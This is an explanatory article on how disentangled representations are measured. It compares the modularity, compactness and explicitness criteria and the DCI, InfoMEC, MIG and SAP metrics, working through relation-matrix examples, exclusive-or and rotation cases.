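# Modularity, compactness and explicitness as separate criteria for disentangled codes

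## Factors, latents and the three criteria

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how models represent data. A neural network usually converts an image into a much shorter list of numbers and works from that list. In an ordinary network, most of those numbers respond to several properties of the image at once, which makes each one hard to interpret. In a disentangled representation, different numbers follow different properties, such as an object's colour and its size. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field's metrics, lists hoped-for benefits including better predictions on later tasks, less need for training examples and easier interpretation. It also notes that the field has no unanimously accepted definition of disentanglement. Since 2018, though, many researchers have worked with three separate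 criteria: modularity, compactness and explicitness.

Suppose a program draws one object on a blank background, using three settings for the object's colour, size and orientation. These settings are the factors, the properties that generated the data. A model then receives only the image and produces a vector, called the code. Each entry of the vector is a latent. The code often has more latents than the data have factors. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) gave every model in its comparison twice as many latents as factors. The first latent might follow colour alone, but it might instead follow a blend of colour and size.

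To find out what a latent follows, an evaluator has to know the true colour, size and orientation behind each image. Most research therefore uses synthetic images. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) rendered 200,000 images of a teapot and recorded five numbers for each: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. Before such measurements became common, researchers mostly judged codes by eye.

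Real photographs rarely come with factor labels. In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025) wanted disentangled codes for plankton, yeast and human cells, but had no factor labels for these images. They trained a model on synthetic shapes with seven known factors (among them 7 colours, 6 scales and 40 orientations), adapted it to the microscope images, and then went back to the synthetic shapes to measure disentanglement. This measurement shows whether the separation survived the adaptation, but it is still an inference that the separation holds for the microscope images.

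The choice of factors also matters. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, where type and colour are different concepts but are correlated. A latent that accurately encodes fruit type will also carry information about colour, however good the model is.

Evaluators usually use a probe, a predictor trained to recover a factor from the code once the model's own training has ended. A probe can be as simple as a weighted sum of the latents or as flexible as another neural network.

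Modularity is the degree to which each latent carries information about at most one factor. Compactness is the degree to which a single latent carries each factor. Explicitness is the degree to which a simple rule can recover factor values from the code, and the usual test is a linear rule. Modularity and compactness are easy to confuse, but modularity concerns the number of factors per latent, while compactness concerns the number of latents per factor.

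### The older ideal and the two groups that split it

The older ideal came from independent component analysis, a method for separating signals that have been added together, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. If the method works perfectly, each output is one of the original signals, possibly louder or softer and in a different order. The matrix that maps the originals to the outputs then has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column.

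Eastwood and Williams took this as the ideal for learned codes too. If there are as many latents as factors, the code should be a rescaled permutation of the factors. For the drawing program, the latents might be twice the size, the orientation and half the colour value, in that order. If there are more latents than factors, some of the latents should follow this pattern and the rest should be inactive, carrying no information about any factor.

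They credit Yang and Amari (1997) with an earlier measure of distance from a permutation. For each row of the matrix, the measure divides every absolute value by the largest in the row, adds up the results and subtracts one. A row of (1, 0, 0) gives an error of 0, and a row of (1, 0.5, 0) gives 0.5. The measure does the same for each column, then adds up all the row and column errors. The row errors penalise latents that mix factors, and the column errors penalise factors that spread over several latents.

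Adding the row and column scores made sense in Yang and Amari's setting, where the matrix is square and loses no information. If each latent there depends on just one factor, each factor must also affect just one latent. This no longer holds when there are more latents than factors. Two latents can then depend only on colour, so each of their rows has one nonzero entry but the colour column has two. Eastwood and Williams therefore reported the two scores separately and added a third for how well a probe predicts the factors.

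Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, came to the three criteria through work on deep embeddings, networks that place images of the same class close together so that a new class can be learned from a handful of examples. They hoped their training method would also produce disentangled embeddings, and they needed a way to check. They say in a footnote that they developed their criteria "in parallel with and independently of" Eastwood and Williams, and call the convergence encouraging. It is some evidence that the division is a natural one, though both groups were reading much the same earlier papers. By Ridgeway and Mozer's account, an earlier measure by Higgins and colleagues captured only modularity, and one by Kim and Mnih captured modularity and compactness but not explicitness. Ridgeway and Mozer disagreed with Eastwood and Williams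 about whether a good code has to be compact.

In *DCI-ES*, an extension of the 2018 framework, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) proved that a code still meets the original single ideal when all three of the original scores are perfect, the probe is linear and there are as many latents as factors. After the scale of each variable is standardised, the code then matches the factors except for their order and signs.

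### Mutual information and the relation matrix

Scoring modularity or compactness requires a number for how strongly one latent relates to one factor. A common choice is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose colour takes four equally likely values. Two yes-or-no questions settle which one an image has, so the uncertainty, or entropy, is 2 bits. A latent that separates warm colours from cold ones, and does nothing more, leaves one question open. Its mutual information with colour is 1 bit. In symbols, with f for the factor and z for the latent,

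I(f; z) = H(f) − H(f | z),

where H(f) is the entropy of the factor and H(f | z) is the entropy that remains once the latent is known.

Correlation would be simpler, but it can miss nonlinear relations. For example, if small, medium and large objects are equally common, a latent that is high for medium objects and equally low for the other two has zero correlation with size. The latent still separates medium objects perfectly from the rest and removes about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of uncertainty about size.

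Hsu and colleagues divide the mutual information by the factor's entropy. This gives a value between 0 and 1, so a factor with four values can be compared with one that has forty. The warm-or-cold latent accounts for half of colour's entropy, so it scores 0.5.

The relation matrix puts all these numbers in one table, with a row for each latent and a column for each factor. The small example below uses invented numbers and leaves out orientation. Each entry is the share of the factor's entropy that the latent accounts for.

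| Latent | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| z2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| z3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row shows how modular a latent is. Latents z1 and z2 carry information only about colour, so both are perfectly modular, even though z2 predicts colour only weakly. Latent z3 carries information mostly about size but also a little about colour, so it is slightly less modular.

Reading down a column tests compactness. Only z3 encodes size. All three latents encode colour, but most of it is in z1. The colour column adds up to 1.3, more than 1, because the latents overlap. Some of the information z2 carries about colour is also in z1.

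A fourth latent with the row (0.0, 0.0) would be inactive. It might be constant, or it might vary with something nobody measured, such as the lighting. Hsu and colleagues remove latents that vary little, so they would remove the constant latent but could keep the one that varies with lighting. Eastwood and Williams would give little weight to both, because neither helps predict the measured factors.

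No row or column of the matrix tests explicitness. An entry of 0.8 shows how much information a latent carries about colour, but not whether the colour values are in order along the latent or scrambled. To test explicitness, the evaluator goes back to a probe and gives it the whole code.

Research groups compute the matrix entries differently. Ridgeway and Mozer sort each latent's values into 20 bins of equal width, then calculate mutual information. Eastwood and Williams take each entry from the probe itself, using either the size of a latent's weight in a sparse linear regression or the share of a random forest's decisions that rely on that latent. The 2022 version of their framework requires every column to sum to 1, so the colour column above could not appear there unchanged. Hsu and colleagues put factors in rows, so readers comparing papers have to check the matrix's orientation. In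 the simulations of *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a study of how such metrics fail, both probe-based and information-based scores needed roughly 500 samples or more to be reliable.

### Rival names

Each criterion has at least two names because two groups worked separately. Eastwood and Williams's framework is called DCI, after the initials of its three scores. Hsu and colleagues call their framework InfoMEC and use Ridgeway and Mozer's terms.

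| What is in question | Eastwood and Williams (DCI) | Ridgeway and Mozer | Hsu and colleagues (InfoMEC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each latent carry at most one factor? | disentanglement | modularity | InfoM |
| Does each factor sit in one latent? | completeness | compactness | InfoC |
| Can factor values be recovered? | informativeness | explicitness | InfoE |

The terms in each of the first two rows are synonyms, but those in the third match only loosely. Informativeness concerns how well a probe of any capacity can recover the factors, while explicitness concerns how simple the probe can be. Eastwood and colleagues separate the two by comparing a noisy copy of the factors with the raw image. A linear probe does quite well on the noisy copy, but the noise limits how accurate any probe can be. A linear probe does badly on the raw image, but a powerful enough probe recovers the factors better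 from the image than any probe can from the noisy copy. The noisy copy is therefore more explicit but less informative than the image. A linear probe's accuracy depends on both properties, and the original DCI paper already acknowledged that its informativeness score depends on the choice of probe.

Both vocabularies are still in use. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports all six scores together. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for video and other sequences, keeps the DCI scores but renames them DCI-M, DCI-C and DCI-E, after modularity, compactness and explicitness. Work on language models also uses different words for latents and factors. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) calls latents "features" and factors "concepts".

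This matters because the definitions are not always consistent. *L-VAE* (Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural, 2025) describes modularity as whether a change in a factor "affects only a single dimension" of the code, which is compactness. By that wording, colour fails in the example above because it changes both z1 and z2, even though those two latents are perfectly modular. A code that put both colour and size into one latent would pass, although it is about as far from modular as a code can be.

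*L-VAE* takes the three properties from Carbonneau and colleagues, who define modularity by two conditions: a factor affects only a subset of the code, and only that factor affects the subset. *L-VAE* reduces the subset to one latent and omits the second condition, which rules out mixing factors in the same latent. Its modularity scores may well be sounder than its definition, because one of the two metrics it uses comes from Higgins and colleagues, and Ridgeway and Mozer class that metric as a measure of modularity and not of compactness.

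Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a similar mistake with the other set of names in *Structural Equation-VAE*. Their metrics section swaps the two definitions, describing disentanglement as the concentration of each factor in a single latent and completeness as the specificity of each latent to a factor. Their results section describes completeness correctly. The scores were unlikely to expose the mistake, because in their table of ablations (runs that switch one component on or off) the changes in the two scores never differ by more than 0.002. Their models have as many latents as factors, and in this square case a matrix with concentrated rows tends to have concentrated columns too.

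"Modularity" also has an older, unrelated meaning in network science. *Modularity and community structure in networks* defines it, up to a constant, as the number of links that fall inside groups of nodes minus the number expected if the links were placed at random. It can be computed from a wiring diagram without any factors. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, start from this sense when they look for groups of densely connected neurons in networks that control a simulated agent.

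In a third sense, borrowed from neuroscience, two functions are modular if knocking out one part of a network impairs the first and spares the second, and knocking out another part does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this on networks trained to perform 11 cognitive tasks. For one pair of tasks, in networks with a smooth S-shaped response function, knocking out sets of individual neurons gave a separation score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 when they first rotated the coordinates and knocked out directions that run across many neurons, and to 0.47 with a more general linear change of coordinates. Modularity as a criterion for disentangled codes, however, applies to the latents as they stand, so a rotation that blends z1 with z3 would spoil it without destroying any information.

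## Modularity, or one factor per latent

A latent is modular if it depends on at most one factor. An evaluator who can set the factors at will can test this directly: hold colour fixed, change everything else about the object, and watch the latent. If it never moves, whichever colour the evaluator picked, then it depends on colour alone or on nothing at all. In symbols, a latent z is modular if there are a single factor f and a function g such that

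z = g(f).

The latent can be any function of f. The function can reverse the order of the colours, merge some of them or scramble them. It can even be constant, because the definition requires the latent to depend on at most one factor. If the encoder adds random noise to its output, the latent's probability distribution must depend on f alone.

Testing whether a latent carries information about only one factor usually gives the same result as testing whether it depends on only one, but not always. A latent that depends only on fruit type fails the information test because type and colour are correlated, so it also carries information about colour. A latent can also depend on two factors but carry no information about either one alone.

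Ridgeway and Mozer point out that the latents of a modular code divide into groups, one per factor, and each group stays the same when the other factors change. Each latent belongs to the group of the factor it depends on, and latents that depend on nothing can go in any group. Every latent in the colour group is then a function of colour alone, so changing the object's size leaves the group unchanged. In the example from the previous section, z1 and z2 form the colour group. Latent z3 would form the size group if it did not also carry a little information about colour.

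Carbonneau and colleagues define modularity for a "subspace" of the code. If a subspace is a set of latents, this still amounts to one factor per latent, since a group that depends only on colour must consist of latents that depend only on colour. But a subspace can also be a direction that runs diagonally across several latents. In this weaker sense, a code is modular if its space splits into directions or planes that each follow one factor, even if they don't align with single latents. Modularity of single latents implies this weaker modularity, but not the reverse.

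Whether a latent counts as modular also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the factors. Eastwood and Williams recorded the red, green and blue of their teapot as three factors, so a latent that follows red plus green mixes two of them. If they had recorded colour as one factor with three components, the same latent would be modular. Carbonneau and colleagues see this as a practical strength. Speech experts cannot list every property that makes up a person's voice, but an evaluator can still check whether speaker identity stays within its own set of latents.

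### Three scores from one matrix

Few learned latents are perfectly modular, so researchers score how modular each one is. Three common scores use the rows of the relation matrix. In the running example, where the columns are colour and size, the rows are (0.8, 0) for z1, (0.4, 0) for z2 and (0.1, 0.9) for z3.

Ridgeway and Mozer compare each row with a template, which keeps the row's largest entry and sets all the others to zero. The template for z3 is (0, 0.9). Write m for an entry of the row, t for the matching entry of the template, θ for the largest entry and N for the number of factors. The deviation from the template is

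δ = Σ (m − t)² / (θ² (N − 1)).

The denominator is the largest value the numerator can take, which it reaches when every factor's share equals the largest one. δ therefore runs from 0 for a pure latent to 1 for an evenly mixed one, and the latent's score is 1 − δ. For z3, δ is 0.1² / 0.9², or about 0.012, so the score is 0.988. Latents z1 and z2 score 1. The code's score is the average of the three, 0.996. Carbonneau and colleagues call this the Modularity score. Their version uses mutual information in bits instead of shares of entropy, but the result is the same if colour and size have the same entropy.

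DCI's disentanglement score, D, uses entropy. Eastwood and Williams divide each row by its sum, so that the entries become proportions p that add up to 1, and compute

D = 1 + Σ p log p,

with the logarithm in base N. The sum is the negative of the entropy of the proportions. The choice of base makes the entropy 1 for an even split, which brings D to 0. For z3 the proportions are 0.1 and 0.9, their entropy is 0.469, and D is 0.531.

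They then take a weighted average over the latents. Each latent's weight is its row sum divided by the sum of the whole matrix. The row sums here are 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0 out of 2.2, so the weights are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.45. The weighted average is 0.787. (A real DCI matrix would come from a probe, but using one matrix for all three scores isolates the effect of the formulas.)

For InfoM, Hsu and colleagues divide the largest entry of each row by the row's sum. For z3 this ratio is 0.9. An even split would give 1/N, so they subtract 1/N and divide by 1 − 1/N to make the scale run from 0 to 1. The score for z3 is then (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. They take the unweighted average over latents, which is 0.933 here.

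| | Modularity score | DCI's D | InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z3 | 0.988 | 0.531 | 0.800 |
| Whole code | 0.996 | 0.787 | 0.933 |

Most of the disagreement comes from how each formula treats the small leak of colour into z3. The Modularity score squares the leak, so one that is one-ninth the size of the main entry lowers the score by about one part in eighty. InfoM's penalty is proportional to the leak. Entropy rises steeply near zero, so under DCI even a trace of a second factor lowers the score sharply. The rest of the disagreement comes from the weights. With equal weights D would be 0.844, but z3 has the largest row sum and pulls the average down.

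The gaps widen as the number of factors grows. A latent that carries two of eight factors equally and nothing about the other six gets 0.86 on the Modularity score, 0.67 on D and 0.43 on InfoM. Subtracting the second-largest entry from the largest would give this latent 0, the same as a latent that mixes all eight. Hsu and colleagues chose a ratio instead because the difference ignores every entry below the top two. When Carbonneau and colleagues gradually mixed neighbouring factors in a simulated code, they judged DCI the best at distinguishing a latent that mixes two factors from one that mixes them all.

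Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) think the entropy formula is too harsh. Their example in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* has 11 factors and 11 latents, and each latent has an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. They consider this code disentangled, but its D score is only 0.6. With the same importances, InfoM would be 0.78 and the Modularity score 0.999. Whether 0.6 is too low depends on the use. The ten small importances add up to a fifth of each latent's total, which might matter a great deal to someone who wants to change one factor and nothing else.

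In their other example, which concerns the weights, one latent has importances of 1 and 0, and the other has 0.01 and 0.09. The second latent is no purer than z3, but D is still 0.957 because the second latent gets only a tenth as much weight as the first. The weights are partly meant to do this, since the second latent hardly helps to predict anything. The matrix is also unusual. A random forest's importances add up to 1 for each factor, so only the lasso version of DCI (the sparse linear regression) could produce it.

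The choice of formula matters less for ranking models than for judging one model alone. Hsu and colleagues scored their trained models with both InfoM and D and found a rank correlation of 0.80, but the two metrics gave very different values. A plain autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, averaged 0.40 on InfoM and 0.12 on D. A modularity value therefore means little unless the reader knows which metric was used.

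### Latents that carry nothing

Carbonneau and colleagues found three faults in the Modularity score, and all three involve latents with little or no information about the measured factors.

They began with a code that copied eight factors exactly, then blended in random noise until only noise remained. They expected a well-calibrated score to end near 0, and most metrics did. The Modularity score stayed too high, which they trace to the division by the largest entry. If a latent is pure noise, its true mutual information with colour and size is zero, but estimates from a finite sample might be 0.002 and 0.001. The division keeps only the ratio between them, so the latent scores 1 − (0.001 / 0.002)², or 0.75, the same as if the entries were 0.8 and 0.4.

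Whether noise should score 0 is debatable. A latent that carries no factors still meets the definition of carrying "at most one", so it is perfectly modular. But a score of 0.75 is hard to defend either way, since it reflects only the errors in two estimates. DCI also has some trouble with noise. With a lasso probe, it scored pure noise above 0.3, because the lasso sets some useless weights to zero but not others. With a random forest, it was well calibrated.

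The Modularity score also has no way to exclude inactive latents. A constant latent has a row of zeros, so the formula divides zero by zero. A latent that encodes an unmeasured factor can also affect the score. Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect copy of eight factors and computed each metric with fewer and fewer of those factors included. The code never changed, so its scores should not have changed either. Most metrics stayed steady, but the Modularity score did not. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that this limits the use of such metrics outside "academic toy problems", since nobody can list every factor behind real data.

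Suppose the code in the running example gains a fourth latent that follows the lighting perfectly, and that this latent's estimated entries for colour and size are 0.002 and 0.001. The code is no less modular than before.

| | Modularity score | DCI's D | InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lighting latent | 0.996 | 0.787 | 0.933 |
| With the lighting latent | 0.934 | 0.786 | 0.783 |

DCI barely changes because the new latent's weight is about 1/700. InfoM drops the most, and its filter for latents that vary little does not exclude this one.

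Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, and in their summary table they do not list the Modularity score as measuring modularity. They note that the random forest needs careful tuning and plenty of data, and that it was by far the slowest method they tested. Hsu and colleagues designed InfoM to avoid these problems. They object that DCI's results are highly sensitive to settings such as tree depth, which some earlier work did not tune.

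A metric can combine the strengths of both. DCI's weights do not depend on its entropy formula, and Carbonneau and colleagues suggest using them in other metrics. With these weights, InfoM would score the example at 0.909 without the lighting latent and 0.908 with it.

None of these repairs would make modularity measure how much information the code contains about the factors. Deleting z3 from the example raises all three scores to a perfect 1, even though the code loses all its information about size. Ridgeway and Mozer say that their average does not show whether each factor is well represented, which they call the code's coverage, and they rely on the explicitness score to measure it. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) point out in *Enriching Disentanglement* that an encoder that maps every image to the same vector is perfectly modular by their definition but useless. A modularity score therefore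 needs to be reported with a measure of informativeness or explicitness.

### Three ways to put two factors in one latent

A latent can fail to be modular in quite different ways. Let a and b be independent factors, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each has an entropy of 1 bit.

The simplest way to break modularity is to pack both factors into one latent. The latent 2a + b takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, one for each combination of the two bits, so it carries all the information about both. Its row in the relation matrix is (1, 1), and it gets 0 on all three scores. The packed code is still perfectly compact, since each factor sits in exactly one latent. Sepliarskaia and colleagues similarly observe, for rectangles that vary in length and width, that any code with only one latent is compact but need not be modular.

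Mutual information does not measure the size of an effect. The packed latent a + 0.01b takes four distinct values, 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01, so an exact calculation again gives the row (1, 1) and a score of 0, even though b barely moves the latent. Sorting the values into 20 bins of equal width, as Ridgeway and Mozer do, puts 0 and 0.01 in one bin and 1 and 1.01 in another. The row becomes (1, 0), and the latent counts as perfectly modular.

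In linear mixing, each latent combines both factors, as in a + b and a − b. When a + b is 0 or 2, it determines both bits, but when it is 1, it shows only that they differ. Each latent carries half a bit of information about each factor, so both rows of the mutual information matrix are (0.5, 0.5) and both latents score 0 for modularity. A linear rule can still recover both factors, because half the sum of the latents is a and half their difference is b.

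The exclusive-or of two bits a and b is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A latent that encodes it depends on both factors, since flipping either bit flips the latent. But its mutual information with each factor is zero, because once the latent is known, a is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is b.

| Latent | Bits about a | Bits about b | Bits about the pair | Bits b adds once a is known |
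|---|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2a + b (packing) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a + b (mixing) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| a xor b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the relation matrix, the exclusive-or latent has the row (0, 0), the same as an inactive latent. No score that compares one latent with one factor at a time can detect that it depends on both factors. For the code (a xor b, b), an evaluator who discards the empty row would report a modularity of 1, because the second latent is pure.

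The grouping argument also fails for the exclusive-or latent. Its information about single factors would allow it in any group, but any group that contains it changes when the other factor changes. The argument holds only under the stronger definition, in which a latent depends on at most one factor.

DCI does a little better because its probe uses all the latents together. A deep enough random forest can predict a from the code (a xor b, b), and it needs both latents equally to do so. The importances for a are then about 0.5 and 0.5, while b needs only the second latent. D comes to about 0.31, which correctly indicates a problem. But the row scores identify the wrong latent. The exclusive-or latent gets a perfect 1 because it helps to predict only a, while the second latent, which is simply b, gets 0.08 because it helps to predict both factors. A lasso probe could not predict a from this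 code, so DCI would miss the problem altogether.

### Scores that look at factors together

Tokui and Sato (2021) aimed to capture interactions that pairwise scores miss in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. Here the target is a factor, one source is a single latent, and the other is the rest of the code. Two of the parts are the information unique to each source. The third is redundant information, which is available from either source, and the fourth is synergistic information, which is available only from both together.

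The definitions involve four unknown parts but give only three equations, one each for the mutual information that the factor shares with the latent, with the rest of the latents, and with all of them jointly. Researchers have proposed many ways to fix the missing value. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews these proposals, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports further inconsistencies in the framework. Rather than choose one, Tokui and Sato assume only that no part is negative and calculate the lowest and highest value each part could have.

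For the code (a xor b, b), these bounds imply that the whole bit of information about a is synergy, because neither latent alone carries any information about a and together they determine it. For the mixed code (a + b, a − b), the bounds do not determine the amount of synergy. Each latent carries half a bit about a and the two together carry one bit, which is compatible with no synergy or with half a bit of it.

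Synergy is common in trained models. Tokui and Sato trained several variants of the variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into noisy latents and reconstruct them, on simple white shapes that varied in form, size, rotation and position. In the β-VAE, a variant with extra pressure to keep the latents simple, size, rotation and both position coordinates were mainly synergistic. In the related β-TCVAE, only rotation was. Ordinary mixing can also produce synergy, so these results do not show that the models had learned exclusive-or.

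The method is an incomplete test of modularity because it measures how one factor spreads over the latents, which is closer to compactness. If the code consists of only the exclusive-or latent, there is no second latent to combine it with, and every term in the decomposition is zero. Tokui and Sato leave the case of several factors in one latent to future work. They expected it to matter little in their models, whose latents were all simple, and they never saw one latent chosen as the best match for more than two factors.

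Treating the latent as the target instead closes the gap. The test measures how much information the other factors add about the latent once the factor it seems to follow is known. For a modular latent, this amount is zero for some choice of factor. The last column of the table above gives the amount when a is the chosen factor. It is zero for the pure latent and one bit for packing, mixing and exclusive-or, which also leave one bit when b is chosen. The test also handles the fruit example, since colour adds nothing about a type-only latent once the type is known. However, estimating information about many factors jointly takes far more samples than estimating it for one pair at a time, which is much of why pairwise scores are still used.

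Zhang and Sugiyama derive a similar test from logic. They call the whole function from factors to code modular if it is a "product function", meaning that each part of the code depends only on its matching factor. They turn this logical definition into metrics by replacing "equals" with a distance and "for all" with a maximum or an average. To compute these metrics, they hold one factor fixed, vary the others, and measure how far the matching part of the code moves. They prove that the result is zero exactly when the function is a product function.

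In the code (a xor b, b), when a is fixed at 0 and b varies, the first latent takes the values 0 and 1, which have a variance of 0.25. The variance is the same when a is fixed at 1. The second latent does not move when b is fixed, so it adds nothing. The total is therefore 0.25, which gives a score of e^(−0.25), or 0.78. Using the largest movement instead of the variance gives a total of 1 and a score of 0.37. Either way, the exclusive-or no longer goes unpenalized, and the penalty correctly falls on the first latent.

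The metrics need no probe and no tuning, and some are smooth enough to serve as training objectives. But they measure distances in the latent's own units, so shrinking the exclusive-or latent to a tenth of its size raises its variance score from 0.78 to 0.998 without making it more modular. They also need images that show the same value of one factor with many values of the others, which real datasets may not contain.

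The variance metric also fixes in advance which part of the code is paired with each factor. In the paper's simulations, a code described as misaligned scored a perfect 1.00 on DCI's D but only 0.74 on the variance metric. An evaluator who does not care which latent follows which factor would have to try different pairings and keep the one that scores highest.

### The rotation objection

Apart from its scale and a sign, the mixed code (a + b, a − b) is the clean code (a, b) rotated by 45 degrees. The four possible inputs still form the corners of a square, their relative distances are unchanged, and rotating the code back restores a and b. All three modularity scores nonetheless fall from 1 to 0.

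Carbonneau and colleagues consider this a flaw in the metrics. They argue that if a code separates its factors perfectly, rotating it leaves the factors just as independent. They want a metric that evaluates the rotated code from the right "point-of-view" and gives it a perfect score.

The table below shows the scores for smaller rotations. It assumes two independent factors with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. All three formulas again take a matrix of mutual informations as input.

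| Rotation | Modularity score | DCI's D | InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Zhang and Sugiyama's simulations, a rotated code scored 0.40 for disentanglement and a perfect 1.00 for informativeness on DCI. Its scores on their own modularity metrics ranged from 0.05 to 0.80, depending on the measure of distance.

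The argument against a rotation-invariant metric is that people want to edit and interpret individual latents, and rotation makes both harder. Someone can make an object larger by changing one latent in a clean code, but in the rotated code they have to change two at once in the right proportion, and they need images with known sizes to find that proportion. A person who inspects one latent of the rotated code sees a blend of colour and size, and knowing that a clean direction exists does not help until they have found it. Language-model features that respond to several concepts pose the same problem.

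It is also unclear how lenient the metric should be. If it searches over all invertible linear maps, not only rotations, a code with as many latents as factors passes whenever a linear rule can recover the factors, which is the usual test for explicitness. If it allows every invertible map, even the exclusive-or code passes, because a and b can be worked out from it. The metric then measures only whether the code contains the information. Rotations are a natural limit because they preserve distances, but they still change what each latent means.

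The objection is strongest when no training method could have found the right axes, a case Eastwood and Williams raise themselves. If the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is unchanged by rotation, like the pair of Gaussian factors in the table, a model can recover the factors only up to a rotation. Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement and completeness scores then depend on an arbitrary angle and are no longer valid, though their informativeness score still is. They considered using the true factors to rotate the code into alignment, but decided against it because a model in use will not have those factors.

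This suggests keeping both scores. The score on the unrotated latents is the one that matters to someone who will read or edit them one at a time. A second score, computed after applying the best rotation found on separate labelled images, would show whether a low first score comes from mixed factors or only from the choice of axes. People who train models need to know which, because a rotated code needs a different fix from one that mixes factors. In the networks of Saha and colleagues, the separation between tasks appeared only after a change of coordinates, so the first score alone would have been misleading.

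Training can encourage the axes to line up with the factors if the objective depends on the choice of axes. Ridgeway and Mozer compared three objectives with the same kind of supervision, on images of video-game characters and photographs of toys. Two of them, the triplet and histogram losses, depend on distances or angles between whole codes. Rotation does not change these, so the losses do not favor any set of axes. The third, their F-statistic loss, selects the few latents on which two classes already differ most and pushes the classes further apart on those. It achieved the highest modularity on both sets of images. This result is consistent with the axes mattering, but the losses also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the axes.

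## Compactness, or one latent per factor

A factor is compact if a single latent carries it, and a code is compact if all its factors are. In the relation matrix, the column of a compact factor has only one nonzero entry. In the running example, size is compact and colour is not.

Eastwood and Williams require each factor to be stored in a single latent. Ridgeway and Mozer allow "one or a few" latents in their definition, but they still count an angle stored in two latents as not compact.

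Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe the property in terms of an intervention, where changing one factor should change only one latent. An evaluator can instead count the latents needed to recover the factor, and the two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose two independent bits, a and b, are encoded as (a + b, b). Changing a moves only the first latent, while changing b moves both, so only a looks compact under the intervention test. But the second latent alone is enough to recover b, while recovering a requires subtracting the second latent from the first, so only b looks compact under the recovery test. A matrix of mutual informations gives the same result as the intervention test, and the weights of a linear probe give the same result as the recovery test. This reversal can occur only when a latent mixes factors, as a + b does.

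### Four scores from the columns

DCI's completeness score, C, applies the entropy formula of the disentanglement score to columns instead of rows:

C = 1 + Σ p log p,

where p is now an entry's share of its column and the base of the logarithm is the number of latents. The colour column (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) has the proportions 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077, which give a C of 0.218. Size gets 1. The score for the whole code is the plain average over factors, 0.609.

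Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG, in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. They subtract the second-largest entry in each column from the largest, then average the gaps over the factors. The gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for colour and 0.9 for size, so MIG is 0.65.

Hsu and colleagues define InfoC like InfoM, but with columns instead of rows. For colour, the largest entry divided by the sum is 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.615. With three latents, this rescales to (0.615 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.423.

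| | Completeness | MIG | InfoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.218 | 0.400 | 0.423 |
| Size | 1 | 0.900 | 1 |
| Whole code | 0.609 | 0.650 | 0.712 |

The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) is slightly older than the others. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, fill the matrix with prediction scores instead of mutual information. For a numerical factor, each entry is the share of the factor's variance explained by a linear regression on one latent. For a categorical factor, it is the accuracy of a classifier that applies simple thresholds to one latent. They then take the gap between the top two entries, as MIG does. With the example's numbers, SAP would also be 0.65.

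A gap depends only on the two largest entries. If z3 stopped encoding colour, completeness would rise to 0.71 and InfoC to 0.75, but MIG would stay at 0.65.

MIG also depends on how much information the best latent carries, while completeness and InfoC depend only on proportions. If noise halves every entry in the matrix, completeness and InfoC stay the same, but MIG falls to 0.325. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, saw this in simulated codes. When they discarded some of the information about the factors but left each factor in its own latent, completeness stayed at 0.99 and MIG fell from 0.99 to 0.45. MIG is therefore confounded as a pure measure of compactness. But a latent that carries almost nothing about a factor can get a perfect completeness score merely because the other latents carry even less, and MIG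 is low in that case.

Completeness has a different weakness. Adding useless latents raises the score, because the base of its logarithm is the number of latents. One constant latent would raise the running example from 0.61 to 0.69, and 97 of them would raise it to 0.91, though colour would be just as spread out. Eastwood and Williams gave all their models ten latents, which avoids the problem within their comparison. Constant latents do not affect InfoC, because Hsu and colleagues filter them out, but the lighting latent from the previous section would raise it to 0.74.

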